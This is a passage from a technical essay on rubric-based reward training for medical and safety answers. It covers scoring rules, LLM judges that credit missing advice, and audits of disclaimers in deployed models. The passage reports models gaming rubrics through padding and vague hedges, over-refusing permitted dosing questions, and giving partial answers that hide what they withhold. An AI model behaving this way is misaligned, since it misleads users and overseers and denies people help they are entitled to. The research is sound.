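| ProRubric, plus a criterion on staying in scope | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

ProRubric raised both scores compared with additive scoring. Its 5,277-character reply about the baby's fever met both physicians' criteria. But ProRubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that additive training had lost. Its answers were also more than three times as long as the starting model's, because it still adds up points from different groups.

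A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10 did as well as strict conjunction, and so did a version of ProRubric that allowed partial credit within each group. The results therefore don't show that strict conjunction is the best rule, and the researchers claim only that scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results does harm. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

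Adding a single criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, helped about as much as grouping. It raised appropriateness under additive scoring from 26.0 to 34.2. This gives some support to Mahmoud and colleagues, who blame rubrics that fail to penalise bloat and error. ProRubric discounts the result because the criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. The criterion also worked mainly by discouraging length. The training judge marked it unmet for 82% of answers padded with checklist terms, but for only 57% of answers with their key sentence removed, close to the 54% for unedited answers. A developer can use such a criterion to discourage padding but shouldn't expect it to protect a warning.

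Two other results in the study may matter more to someone choosing a method. The first came from combining ProRubric with a mild drift penalty. Coverage reached 30.5, appropriateness held at 48.0 and answers averaged 4,900 characters, a much better balance for safety advice than either score alone would suggest. The second came from training the model, without reinforcement learning, to imitate RubricHub's released answers, each chosen by rubric score as the best of six. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the starting model, and coverage matched ProRubric's. Using a rubric to pick good answers was evidently much safer than letting a model search for whatever would score well on it. However, the model's score on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, fell by 5.7 points.

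Language models assigned all these scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both coverage and appropriateness. Its agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On hedging it did somewhat worse, at 0.61 compared with 0.66. Under additive scoring, appropriateness fell by 28 points when DeepSeek was the judge, but by only 8 points with a judge from the same family as the training judge. The two judges often disagreed about whether long answers met the physicians' criteria.

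Without seeing a rubric, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna both preferred the starting model to the one trained on additive scores, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they reached a stable decision. These judges were also divided over ProRubric. DeepSeek preferred the starting model to the ProRubric model in only 33% of such pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%. There is therefore good evidence that additive scoring made answers worse, but it is not settled whether ProRubric made them better.

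### The ibuprofen answer under both rules

A small rubric shows what each rule would do to the ulcer warning. Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen to take for back pain, and the rubric has six criteria worth one point each, in three groups:

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Taking it | Gives the dose and daily limit; says to take it with food |
| Bleeding | Names blood thinners and past ulcers as risks; tells people at risk to ask a doctor or pharmacist first |
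| General advice | Says the assistant is not a doctor; reminds the user to drink water |

This comparison uses three answers. The original is the same five sentences as before. The padded answer replaces the ulcer warning with "Remember to drink plenty of water." The improved answer drops "I am an AI, not a doctor" and ends the ulcer warning with "so ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking it".

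| Scoring rule | Original | Padded | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Conjunctive | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Conjunctive, with a failure clause for the dose | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunctive, with the clause but no general advice | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Additive, with no general advice | 75% | 50% | 100% |

Under additive scoring, all three answers get the same total because each meets four criteria. The answer that replaces a warning about a possibly fatal bleed with a reminder to drink water therefore loses no points.

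Conjunctive scoring alone hurts the original answer. Its ulcer warning names the people at risk but does not tell them what to do, so it fails its group and earns nothing. The padded answer gets full credit for general advice and ties with the improved answer. The failure clause helps by voiding the first group if an answer gives a dose without saying who is at higher risk of bleeding, so the padded answer loses its credit for the dose.

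The largest improvement comes from deleting the two criteria for general advice. Without them, even additive scoring ranks the answers correctly, although an answer with no warning still gets half marks. Before choosing a scoring rule, a developer should therefore ask what a reader would do differently if an answer failed each criterion. The table has no criterion that rewards "Ibuprofen may ease back pain only slightly", so training could remove that sentence without lowering the score.

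Conjunctive scoring can also be slow to teach a warning that has two parts. In the bleeding group, naming the people at risk adds to the expected reward by

$$\frac{2}{6} \times p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the answer also tells them to ask first. If the model does that 20% of the time, naming the risk is worth 0.07. Additive scoring would pay 0.17 whatever else the answer contained. Conjunctive scoring pays more only once $p$ passes 50%. Until then the model has less reason to write half a warning, and half a warning may be what it needs to learn first. Very large groups make this worse. When the researchers merged each checklist into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared had identical rewards, which left the model nothing to learn from.

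Grouping also turns minor criteria into compulsory ones. In the car accident rubric, the emergency group fails if the answer does not tell the user to avoid eating and drinking, even if it tells them to go straight to hospital. The communication group fails if the answer does not end with a summary that repeats the main safety message. That clause may suit a long answer, but in a short one it requires the repetition developers are trying to prevent. A group should contain only what a reader needs to act safely, and someone with medical knowledge should read the failure clauses before training starts.

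### Credit for advice that is not there

Both rules assume that the judge can tell whether an answer contains the advice. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found that judges often give credit for missing content, which they call vacuous credit. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to attend check-ups and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met. Empty assurances, generic safety advice and defensive qualifications can all earn vacuous credit.

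They measured the problem with a deletion test. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that met it but leave the generic statements. In a second version, it removed the generic statements and kept the required content. The figures show how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
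|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini still gave credit for about seven in ten pieces of advice when they were no longer in the response. A safety warning could therefore disappear during training while the judge kept crediting the model for giving it. GPT-5.4-mini is a small, cheap judge, but developers often choose such judges because training needs so many verdicts.

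One mistaken verdict can also reverse what the model learns from an answer. Suppose GRPO compares four answers to a question, three of which score 0.5. The fourth should score 0.4 but gets 0.6 because the judge marks a warning as present when it isn't. That puts the fourth answer above the average of 0.525, so training makes it more likely. With the correct score, it would be below the average of 0.475, and training would make it less likely.

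Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion and use the lowest:

$$\rho = \min(u_{\mathrm{sat}},\, u_{\mathrm{cov}},\, u_{\mathrm{sup}})$$

The first score is for meeting the requirement, the second for containing the required information or action, and the third for having evidence behind it. Suppose the criterion is to send people at risk of bleeding to a pharmacist, and the answer says only "Your safety matters, so always use medicines responsibly." A lenient judge might give 0.8 for meeting the requirement and 0.9 for evidence. If it gives 0 for containing the advice, the whole criterion scores 0, whereas an average would have given 0.57. However, the same judge gives all three scores, so if it wrongly finds the advice in the answer, all three may be too high.

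Their second safeguard, which does not depend on that judge, is a multiple-choice test on the facts the answer should contain. A small model takes the test after reading only the answer. The researchers discard any question the model gets right without reading the answer. A developer could test warnings this way by asking what someone who takes warfarin should do before the first tablet.

The method also pairs each question with a copy that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, and gives the copy its own rubric. For warnings, the changed fact could be whether the user takes blood thinners. But if the rubric for the user who is not at risk merely leaves the warning out, a model can give the warning to everyone without losing points. That rubric needs a penalty for irrelevant warnings.

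MetaRubric improved scores on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, by 2.5 to 3.2 points. The whole system produced that gain, and it also rewrites criteria and changes their weights during training, so the gain is weak evidence for the effect of the lowest-score rule alone.

Mahmoud and colleagues examined the same weakness in the model being trained. At each checkpoint, they asked three stronger models to check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge is therefore worth paying for, but the model that filled its answers with disclaimers was trained with GPT-OSS-120B, so the better judge did not prevent that problem.

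The most common error, in 33% of the wrongly credited cases, was accepting one part of a criterion that required several. In another 17%, the answer made the main claim but lacked a required reason, contrast or qualification. A judge that makes these errors will accept "see a doctor" when the rubric requires "see a doctor if the pain lasts more than ten days".

Conjunctive scoring relies on a skill that these judges lack. The car accident rubric has about eight criteria per group. If a judge got each verdict right 92% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all eight in a group right only 51% of the time. Short groups with one condition per criterion are easier to judge.

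Under the judge's instructions in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, an answer can meet a criterion containing "such as" or "including" without giving every example. An answer that mentions only one of the two signs would therefore meet the criterion "Lists warning signs such as black stools and vomiting blood". If both signs matter, each should have its own criterion.

### When refusing is the easiest way to score

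A rubric can make a refusal the safest way to earn points. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, describe a system that revises the rubric while the model trains, using a record of earlier failures and repairs. In one of their worked examples, a user who has missed a dose of the antibiotic amoxicillin asks whether to double the next one. The model declines to advise on dosing and tells the user to contact a doctor or pharmacist.

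The old rubric made this a good strategy. It gave 1.00 point for avoiding harmful advice, 1.00 for not changing a dose without enough context, 0.75 for recommending a clinician or pharmacist, and 0.50 for cautious language. A refusal could earn all 3.25 points without any knowledge of amoxicillin. Practical next steps on a low-risk question were worth only 0.75. A helpful answer could score 3.00, less than the refusal, if the judge counted "skip the missed dose" as a change of dose.

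After the revision, the model said to take the missed dose when the user remembered it, unless the next dose was nearly due, and not to take a double dose. It suggested checking the label or asking a pharmacist if the instructions differed, and seeking medical care for a rash, trouble breathing or severe diarrhoea. Both referrals are conditional. The example is an illustration and does not show how often the revised rubric produced such answers.

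A flat penalty for refusing, which a developer might add after seeing the first reply, would be risky because the easiest way to avoid it is to state a dose in every case, even when the right dose depends on a child's weight or on kidney disease. A narrower fix would give little credit for cautious wording that would fit any question, and more for practical guidance on when to get help. For the amoxicillin question, the item "gives safe next steps and names a symptom that needs urgent care" could replace the separate points for cautious language and for mentioning a pharmacist.

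Wu, Zhang and colleagues similarly revised a rubric that rewarded hedging. A model had answered a biology question correctly but vaguely, with words such as "probably". The rubric gave 0.40 points for acknowledging uncertainty and 0.75 for mentioning two relevant facts. The revision cut these to 0.10 and 0.35 and added 0.75 for explaining why the chosen answer was right. If both answers count as containing two facts, the vague answer's score falls from 2.65 to 1.95, while that of a direct, well-explained answer rises from 2.25 to 2.60. Where doubt is justified, as with ibuprofen and back pain, the rubric should still reward hedges, but only those that say what is uncertain.

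Excessive refusal was a recurring problem in their training runs and the main fault behind 63 of the 334 revisions that corrected bad behaviour. Such revisions fell from 20 in the first 80 steps to 5 in the last 80, but excessive refusal persisted longer than most of the other faults. Revising the rubric for each question during training gave a HealthBench score of 35.9, against 34.0 with the initial rubrics unchanged. That score measures coverage, which also rose in the model that made the advice to call 911 hard to find. Developers who revise rubrics this way therefore still need a separate test of whether readers can find the warning.

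## Scoring partial refusals

For a missed dose of amoxicillin, a full answer is both safe and more useful than a refusal. Other questions call for something in between. Asked how many ibuprofen tablets would kill a person, a model might reply:

1. I won't say how much ibuprofen would be lethal.
2. Adults should take no more than six 200 mg tablets in 24 hours.
3. If anyone has taken more than that, call a poison centre now.
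4. If you are thinking of hurting yourself, call a crisis line or the emergency services.

A scorer that judges each sentence separately will undervalue most of this. The first sentence gives no information, and the second answers a different question. Under Wu and colleagues' weights, replacing the first sentence with one that states the lethal amount could raise the reward for that sentence from −0.8 to +0.8.

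A deletion test can't measure the value of leaving out a number, because it only measures the effect of sentences that are present. Deleting the first sentence makes the reply less open but just as safe, since the safety comes from the omission. An insertion test can measure the omission's value. The tester adds the withheld number, scores the whole reply again and credits the difference to the original reply as a whole.

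### What users liked and what scorers rewarded

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared five ways of responding to a question that might have a harmful purpose:

| Strategy | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaboration |
| Explanation-based refusal | Declines and gives a reason |
| Redirection | Declines but offers related information |
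| Partial compliance | Gives general information, stays vague about specifics and does not mention refusing |
| Full compliance | Answers completely |

The researchers paired neutral questions with a benign and a malicious purpose. For example, a person asking how to light a fire without matches was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. GPT-4o wrote one answer of each kind to every question. Each of 480 US participants then rated one answer to each of eight questions on seven-point scales, imagining that they had a benign purpose for four of the questions and a malicious purpose for the other four. This produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

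Participants liked full compliance best whatever their assigned purpose, and they liked direct refusal least. Partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of direct refusal on every positive measure, including helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Explanations and redirection fell in between, with explanations slightly ahead, particularly on transparency.

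User satisfaction therefore cannot be the only target. A reward fitted to these ratings would favour a complete answer for both the camper and the arsonist. Asking users whether the answer was ethically appropriate would not fix this, because their ethical judgements depended strongly on the kind of answer they saw, even after the researchers accounted for the purpose of the request.

Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, on their own questions and on 440 from CASE-Bench, a set of questions that look harmful but can have innocent explanations. Partial compliance often ranked last among the four refusal strategies. When the purpose was malicious, several scorers ranked direct refusal first. On the CASE-Bench questions, however, two reward models ranked full compliance first even for malicious purposes.

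All six scorers rated whole answers, so the results don't show why partial compliance lost points. One cause may be vagueness, since many reward models penalise hedges. Another may be the lack of a refusal, which can make an answer to a malicious request look like compliance.

Nine language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used partial compliance less often than the other refusal strategies. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to reward models. That explanation is plausible, but they did not train any models to test it. The nine language models are also well behind current ones.

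The study measured people's reactions, so it cannot show that partial compliance prevents harm. The researchers had screened every answer for harmful content, including the complete ones. Participants were also playing roles in single exchanges, while someone with real malicious intent could ask follow-up questions until the vague answer became specific.

### Saying what the answer leaves out

Partial compliance, as the study defines it, is also open to an objection about honesty, because it "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". The prompt used to generate the answers prohibited any mention of refusing part of the request or of limitations in the response.

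A partial answer to the question about a lethal amount might be "The effects of too much ibuprofen depend on body weight, general health and other medicines." A reader could conclude that nobody knows anything more precise. A nurse with a good reason to ask would not learn that the model had withheld information, and a parent whose child had swallowed tablets might waste time rewording the question. Participants rated partial compliance as less compliant than a full answer, so they noticed that something was missing. But a reader who notices this still doesn't know whether the model lacked the information or withheld it.

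A model that partially refuses a request can be open about what it is withholding. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5. A user asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from 25 metres away. The model listed the kinds of detail it would not provide and explained that they could enable harm. It then pointed to safety standards, licensed professionals and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

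OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, similarly requires a model to say explicitly when it cannot fulfil an instruction and then try to follow the rest. The rule mainly concerns requests beyond the model's abilities, but the reason for it applies equally to information the model withholds, since a user who knows what is missing can look for it elsewhere. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for steering a model's answers, also keeps the refusal explicit and adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

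People may like a partial refusal less when it is open about what is being withheld. Redirection was the closest thing to an open partial refusal in Zheng and colleagues' study, and participants liked it less than partial compliance. But it offered information on a related topic instead of part of the answer, so it is unclear whether participants disliked the open refusal or the lack of a partial answer. Showing people the same partial answer with and without a sentence stating what was withheld would separate these explanations.

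Stating what a response leaves out could also help someone trying to get around the refusal. But the statement can be brief. For example, "I won't say how much ibuprofen would be lethal" repeats only what the user asked for.

### A warning attached to a harmful answer

A model can also make the opposite mistake by giving everything the user asked for and adding a warning. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) tested 70 models on 509 harmful programming requests, such as requests for malware. They sorted the responses into refusals, refusals with harmless information, answers with a warning and answers without one, and counted both kinds of answer as harmful.

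The paper argues that a warning leaves the dangerous content in place and shifts responsibility to the user, who may ignore the warning. A warning can also make an answer look more carefully moderated than it is. The paper acknowledges the opposing view that warnings give context and encourage responsible use. Its labelling results give a reason to doubt how much warnings achieve. Three people labelled 1,000 answers and agreed very closely, but one of the two main causes of disagreement was a labeller overlooking a brief warning in a long answer. Ordinary readers will probably miss such warnings more often.

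Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Do-Not-Answer*, collected 939 questions that they thought models should not simply answer. They counted general advice with a suitable disclaimer as safe, and thought that for a health question it could be better than no answer. *Code Red!* based its labels on this scheme and matched its "answer with a warning" label to the scheme's category for cautious answers with disclaimers, but counted such answers as harmful.

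The two verdicts are easier to reconcile if we separate accidental harm from deliberate harm. A warning can prevent accidental harm, because a reader who doesn't want a stomach bleed has a reason to heed the advice about blood thinners. It does very little against deliberate harm, so the fraction of harm prevented in the formula for a warning's value is then close to zero. Wang and colleagues had questions about medicine and law in mind, while Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose clearly malicious requests and discarded those with a legitimate use.

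A disclaimer is an unreliable sign of safety even under the more lenient scheme. In *Do-Not-Answer*, some answers from two of the six models began by declining the request or objecting to it, then gave comprehensive harmful strategies. A scorer that credited the opening sentence would have rewarded part of a harmful answer.

### Advice about eating disorders

Eating disorders make this distinction harder to apply, because someone who is ill may want the food restriction that harms them. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger et al., 2026) tested three small open-weight models released in 2024 (Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 11,712 prompts about food. Each prompt combined a statement about the user with a request, either of which could be neutral or risky. A risky statement might disclose anorexia or claim that a doctor had approved the question, and a risky request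 might ask for a meal plan of no more than 1,000 calories.

The models refused completely in 64.30% of answers, did not refuse in 35.46%, and partly refused in only 0.24%. The study defines partial refusal more broadly than usual, counting any answer that declines or adds a safety qualification but still gives advice the user can act on, even if the model withholds nothing. A typical example first recommends a specialist and then supplies the meal plan. Pucci and colleagues call this "disclaimer-compliance".

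A clinician who specialises in eating disorders and co-wrote the paper rated 268 of the answers. The table combines the three models' results and counts partial refusals as advice.

| User's statement | Request | Full refusals | Answers giving advice | Advice rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 1 | 68 | 78% |
| Neutral | Risky | 0 | 63 | 29% |
| Risky | Neutral | 31 | 38 | 18% |
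| Risky | Risky | 28 | 39 | 38% |

The clinician rated all 60 full refusals safe, but only 93 of the 208 answers that gave advice. In this sample, no model fully refused a risky request when the user's statement was neutral, even though a 1,000-calorie limit is itself a sign of danger. The clinician's comments also describe answers that add a disclaimer but still comply as unsafe when they recommend portions, calories or low-calorie foods. The sample had only ten partial refusals, too few to show how often they are safe, and one clinician's ratings of small, older models are weak evidence about current systems.

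The experts the researchers consulted wanted answers to balance empathy with safety, so these ratings don't mean that models should always refuse. The experts warned that only pointing an isolated person to an institution's website may not be enough, and suggested pauses or reflective questions, such as asking whether the user is sure they want to know. A useful partial refusal here might decline to give the calorie plan, explain why and respond to what the user said about their illness.

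Scoring each sentence separately would miss most of the danger. A referral to a specialist and a suggestion of grilled fish both look harmless on their own, but the clinician often objected to giving someone with an eating disorder any food rules at all. Whoever judges safety therefore has to read the whole conversation.

### Rewarding safe completions

OpenAI has trained models with rewards based on the output rather than on the decision to refuse. Its earlier method, refusal training, taught a model to decide from the prompt whether to answer fully or decline. Yuan and colleagues use the pyrotechnics question to show how this can fail. OpenAI's o3 gave full instructions when the request sounded technical, but refused when the user asked for the same information in more suspicious-sounding words.

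The newer method, called safe completions, first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer within safety limits, and a refusal that gives a reason and alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward for the whole answer is

$$r = h \times s$$

where $s$ measures safety and $h$ measures helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, through relevant alternatives and a clear, well-reasoned refusal.

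Multiplying the scores, like conjunctive scoring, prevents a high score on one measure from making up for a zero on the other. A harmful answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, whatever warnings it includes. A flat refusal with $s = 1$ and $h = 0.1$ gets a reward of 0.1, while a safe partial answer with $h = 0.6$ gets 0.6.

Multiplying helpfulness by safety still allows trade-offs between those extremes. Suppose adding more detail raises helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.9 but lowers safety from 1 to 0.7. The reward rises from 0.60 to 0.63, so the model learns to include the risky detail. A developer who wants a firm limit can set the reward to zero whenever safety falls below a threshold.

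Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of safety training on models that were otherwise identical, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. Reviewers saw pairs of answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They rated the safety of each answer and chose the more helpful one or marked a tie.

| Model | Rated safe | Chosen as more helpful |
|---|---|---|
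| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled comparison is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models differ in many other ways. The controlled comparison shows a large gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety. On about 9,000 prompts scored by an automatic grader, the controlled safe-completion model was also safer than the refusal-trained model when the user's intent was unclear, and its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activities.

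The grader also rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, where a flat refusal scored 1 and a partial answer or a useful alternative scored 3. Some of the improvement on that scale follows from how OpenAI defined it. The reviewers' choices are more convincing because the reviewers did not use the scale.

These results show that a developer can reward partial answers without making a model less safe overall, but not that the model always admits to withholding something. Openness is one of two kinds of indirect helpfulness in the reward, and an answer can score highly on either. A vague answer that seems to address the request might therefore earn a high score without mentioning what it leaves out.

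### A scoring procedure

Separate judgements of safety, usefulness and openness avoid this problem. The procedure below is a proposal that nobody has yet tested in training.

The judge first decides whether the whole answer is safe, given the conversation. For accidental harm, the judge should read the answer as written, since a good warning can lower the risk. For deliberate harm, the judge should ignore the warnings and disclaimers and decide whether the remaining text would help someone cause it. The answer must pass both tests.

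The instructions should state when a disclaimer is required, because judges may otherwise disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's *Model Spec* and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42). In one case, o3 marked an answer as a violation because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it because the answer gave only educational examples.

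If the answer is safe, the judge rates its usefulness against the best safe answer. Comparing it with a complete answer would penalise the model for rightly withholding information. Sentence-level feedback can help by showing which of the permitted information is present, clear and relevant. The sentence containing the refusal should not lose points for being uninformative.

The judge then checks whether the answer is open about what it withholds. An answer that withholds nothing passes automatically, unless it claims to withhold something. For example, an answer fails if it says "I can't provide a meal plan" and then provides one.

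One way to combine the three is

$$R = S\,(0.8\,U + 0.2\,T)$$

where $S$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, $U$ is usefulness from 0 to 1, and $T$ is 1 if the answer is open about any withholding and 0 if it is not. The weights are illustrative. For the question about a lethal number of tablets, the scores might be:

| Reply | $S$ | $U$ | $T$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the lethal amount and adds a warning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
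| "The effects depend on body weight and general health" | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Daily limit, poison centre and crisis line only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The same help, and says what it withholds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

If a developer divides the usefulness score among sentences, a verdict that the response is unsafe should cancel the credit for every sentence. Otherwise, a referral at the start of a harmful meal plan would still earn points.

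A tester can check the scorer before training by making small edits to the last reply. Adding the lethal amount should reduce the reward to zero, even with a warning attached. Removing "I won't say how much ibuprofen would be lethal" should lower only the openness score, and replacing the poison centre advice with a general remark about safety should lower only the usefulness score. The tester should also try questions that need no withholding, such as the original one about back pain. An answer to that question without the daily limit should lose most of its usefulness score, even if the model is open about withholding it.

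## Checking whether the trained model's caveats appear where they help

A scorer that passes every test before training can still produce a model that warns the wrong people, because training may lead the model to give kinds of answers that the tests did not include. The developer therefore has to audit the trained model's answers too. Counting caveats is not enough, because a model that warns at random can give as many as one that warns people at risk.

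### Four measures

The audit needs pairs of test conversations. In one version the user mentions something that makes a hazard real, such as taking blood thinners, and in the other the user rules it out. Someone who knows the subject decides beforehand which caveat the first user needs most. The developer then runs the model on both versions, before and after training, and records four things:

| Measure | What to record |
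|---|---|
| Frequency | The share of answers with each kind of caveat |
| Selectivity | The share of at-risk users who get the critical caveat, and the share of other users who get it |
| Position | The share of at-risk users who get it in the first 100 words |
| Effect on readers | The share of readers who then make the right choice, both at risk and not |

To measure how often caveats appear, an evaluation should count hedges, disclaimers, warnings and referrals separately, because training can remove one kind and add another. It should also count caveats inside other sentences, since the trained model may put them there instead of in sentences of their own.

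An average position would be misleading because it would leave out answers without the warning. A model that warned only one user in ten, but always in the first sentence, would score very well. Counting a missing warning as a failure avoids this. The limit should be a number of words rather than a fraction of the answer, because three-quarters of the way through is 75 words into a 100-word answer and 600 words into an 800-word one. The rubric-trained answer that first mentioned 911 after about 350 words would pass the first two measures and fail this one. The 100-word limit is arbitrary, and a developer who knows how far users read should base the limit on that instead.

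For the last measure, chat logs are a poor substitute for an experiment. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that logs record what users say next but not most of their beliefs or later decisions. A user who reads the ulcer warning and decides not to take the tablets may never send another message. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a better design, in which 1,298 people were randomly assigned to get help from a language model or another source and then chose a course of action in medical scenarios. A test of caveats could randomly assign people to answers from one of two versions of a model and have them make the same kind of choice.

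### Two models with the same caveat rate

Suppose 1,000 people ask about ibuprofen, and 200 of them mention blood thinners or a past ulcer. Two models each give the ulcer warning to 300 people:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users warned | 60 of 200 (30%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Other users warned | 240 of 800 (30%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| All users warned | 30% | 30% |
| Difference between the groups | 0 points | 75 points |
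| At-risk users not warned | 140 | 20 |

The overall rate can also depend on who is asking. If half the users were at risk, model A would still warn 30% of all users, but model B would warn 52.5%. Two audits of the same model can therefore produce different rates just because they used different questions.

The difference between the groups should not become a target. At the illustrative values used earlier (+49.9 units for warning someone at risk, −0.1 for warning anyone else), model A's warnings are worth 2,970 units and model B's 8,970. A model that warned all 1,000 people would show no difference between the groups, yet its warnings would be worth 9,900 units, because warning one person at risk outweighs needlessly warning several hundred others. The audit therefore records both shares. This calculation covers only one hazard, though, and a model that warned everyone about every hazard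 would write answers that few people finish.

### How often deployed models add caveats

Published audits mostly measure how often caveats appear, and their results look contradictory. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports that medical disclaimers fell from 26.3% of answers for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) found that 85% of answers recommended a professional and 11% contained a disclaimer.

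| | Sharma and colleagues | Flathers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 common web searches on five medical topics | 19 mental health cases, each with five questions, written as if by a clinician, a caregiver or a patient |
| Models | 17, of which four date from 2025 | 41 |
| Disclaimers | 0.97% for the 2025 models | 11% |
| Referrals | Not counted | 85% |

Most of the contrast comes from what the researchers counted. Sharma and colleagues counted statements that the model is not a medical professional and excluded advice to consult a doctor. Their 0.97% is therefore comparable with the 11%, but it doesn't measure referrals.

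The choice of questions matters almost as much. The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Disclaimers were therefore already almost absent for questions like the one about ibuprofen. Flathers and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, using only mental health questions, and found disclaimers in about 13% of its answers. The model may have changed between the two audits, and the definitions differ slightly, but a gap between 81% and 13% is a good reason not to compare rates from different sets of questions.

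A few models can also dominate an average. In the 2026 audit, 21 of the 41 models gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave them in 91% and accounted for about a fifth of all disclaimers. Among later models, Qwen 3.7 Plus gave disclaimers to 51% of patients, Grok 4.6 to 40% and Qwen 3.8 Max to only 4%. The researchers found no clear pattern across developers or generations.

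The referral figure is less certain than the disclaimer figure. Human coders who checked a sample of the answers found referrals in 74%, while the language model that labelled the answers found them in 85%. The coders also agreed poorly with each other about referrals (0.39 after correcting for chance) but well about disclaimers (0.79).

The same audit comes close to measuring whether models fit their caveats to the reader. Models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and in 66% of answers to clinicians. Some models adapted much more than others. Claude Opus 4.5 referred 18% of clinicians and 86% of patients, while GPT-5 mini referred 87% and 100%. Fewer referrals for clinicians make sense, since telling a psychiatrist to consult a professional is usually pointless. But the clinicians' messages named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that had one, and the patients'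 messages in only seven of them, so the models may have responded partly to the missing diagnosis.

Models that adapt to the reader can also tell patients less. When asked an open question about binge-eating disorder, models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved in the US for the condition, to 92% of clinicians and 18% of patients. When asked specifically about medication, they recommended it to 79% of patients. Checking only for missing caveats would not reveal this omission.

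The trained model seems to include specific warnings much more reliably than disclaimers. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative that can cause dependence) for generalised anxiety, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that it should not be the first choice. This comes from a keyword search, which does not show whether a reader would understand the warning. Still, it suggests that a model can drop the disclaimer "I am an AI, not a doctor" almost entirely and keep informative caveats.

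### Urgent cases and urgent words

Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, measured selectivity more directly. They took 227 real patient queries that a doctor and a psychologist had already sorted by urgency, and sent them to four models from 2024 and 2025. They then graded the 908 answers on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer or referral up to advice to seek care urgently.

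Referrals appeared in 97% of answers, even though a third of the queries were mild enough that online advice was sufficient at first. A reader could therefore infer little about the patient's condition from whether a model gave a referral, but more from its wording, since all four models gave stronger referrals as urgency rose.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had 88% and 89% of their answers in the top two grades, but their counts of urgent referrals imply opposite errors. GPT-4o gave 23, two of them for mild complaints, so at most 21 of the 40 most urgent queries got one. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 87, nine of them for mild complaints. Even if all 40 of the most urgent queries got one, at least 38 went to patients who needed only an ordinary appointment. Some of the 40 may have needed a prompt visit rather than an emergency department, so the 19 or more that GPT-4o did not refer urgently may not all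 have received dangerous answers.

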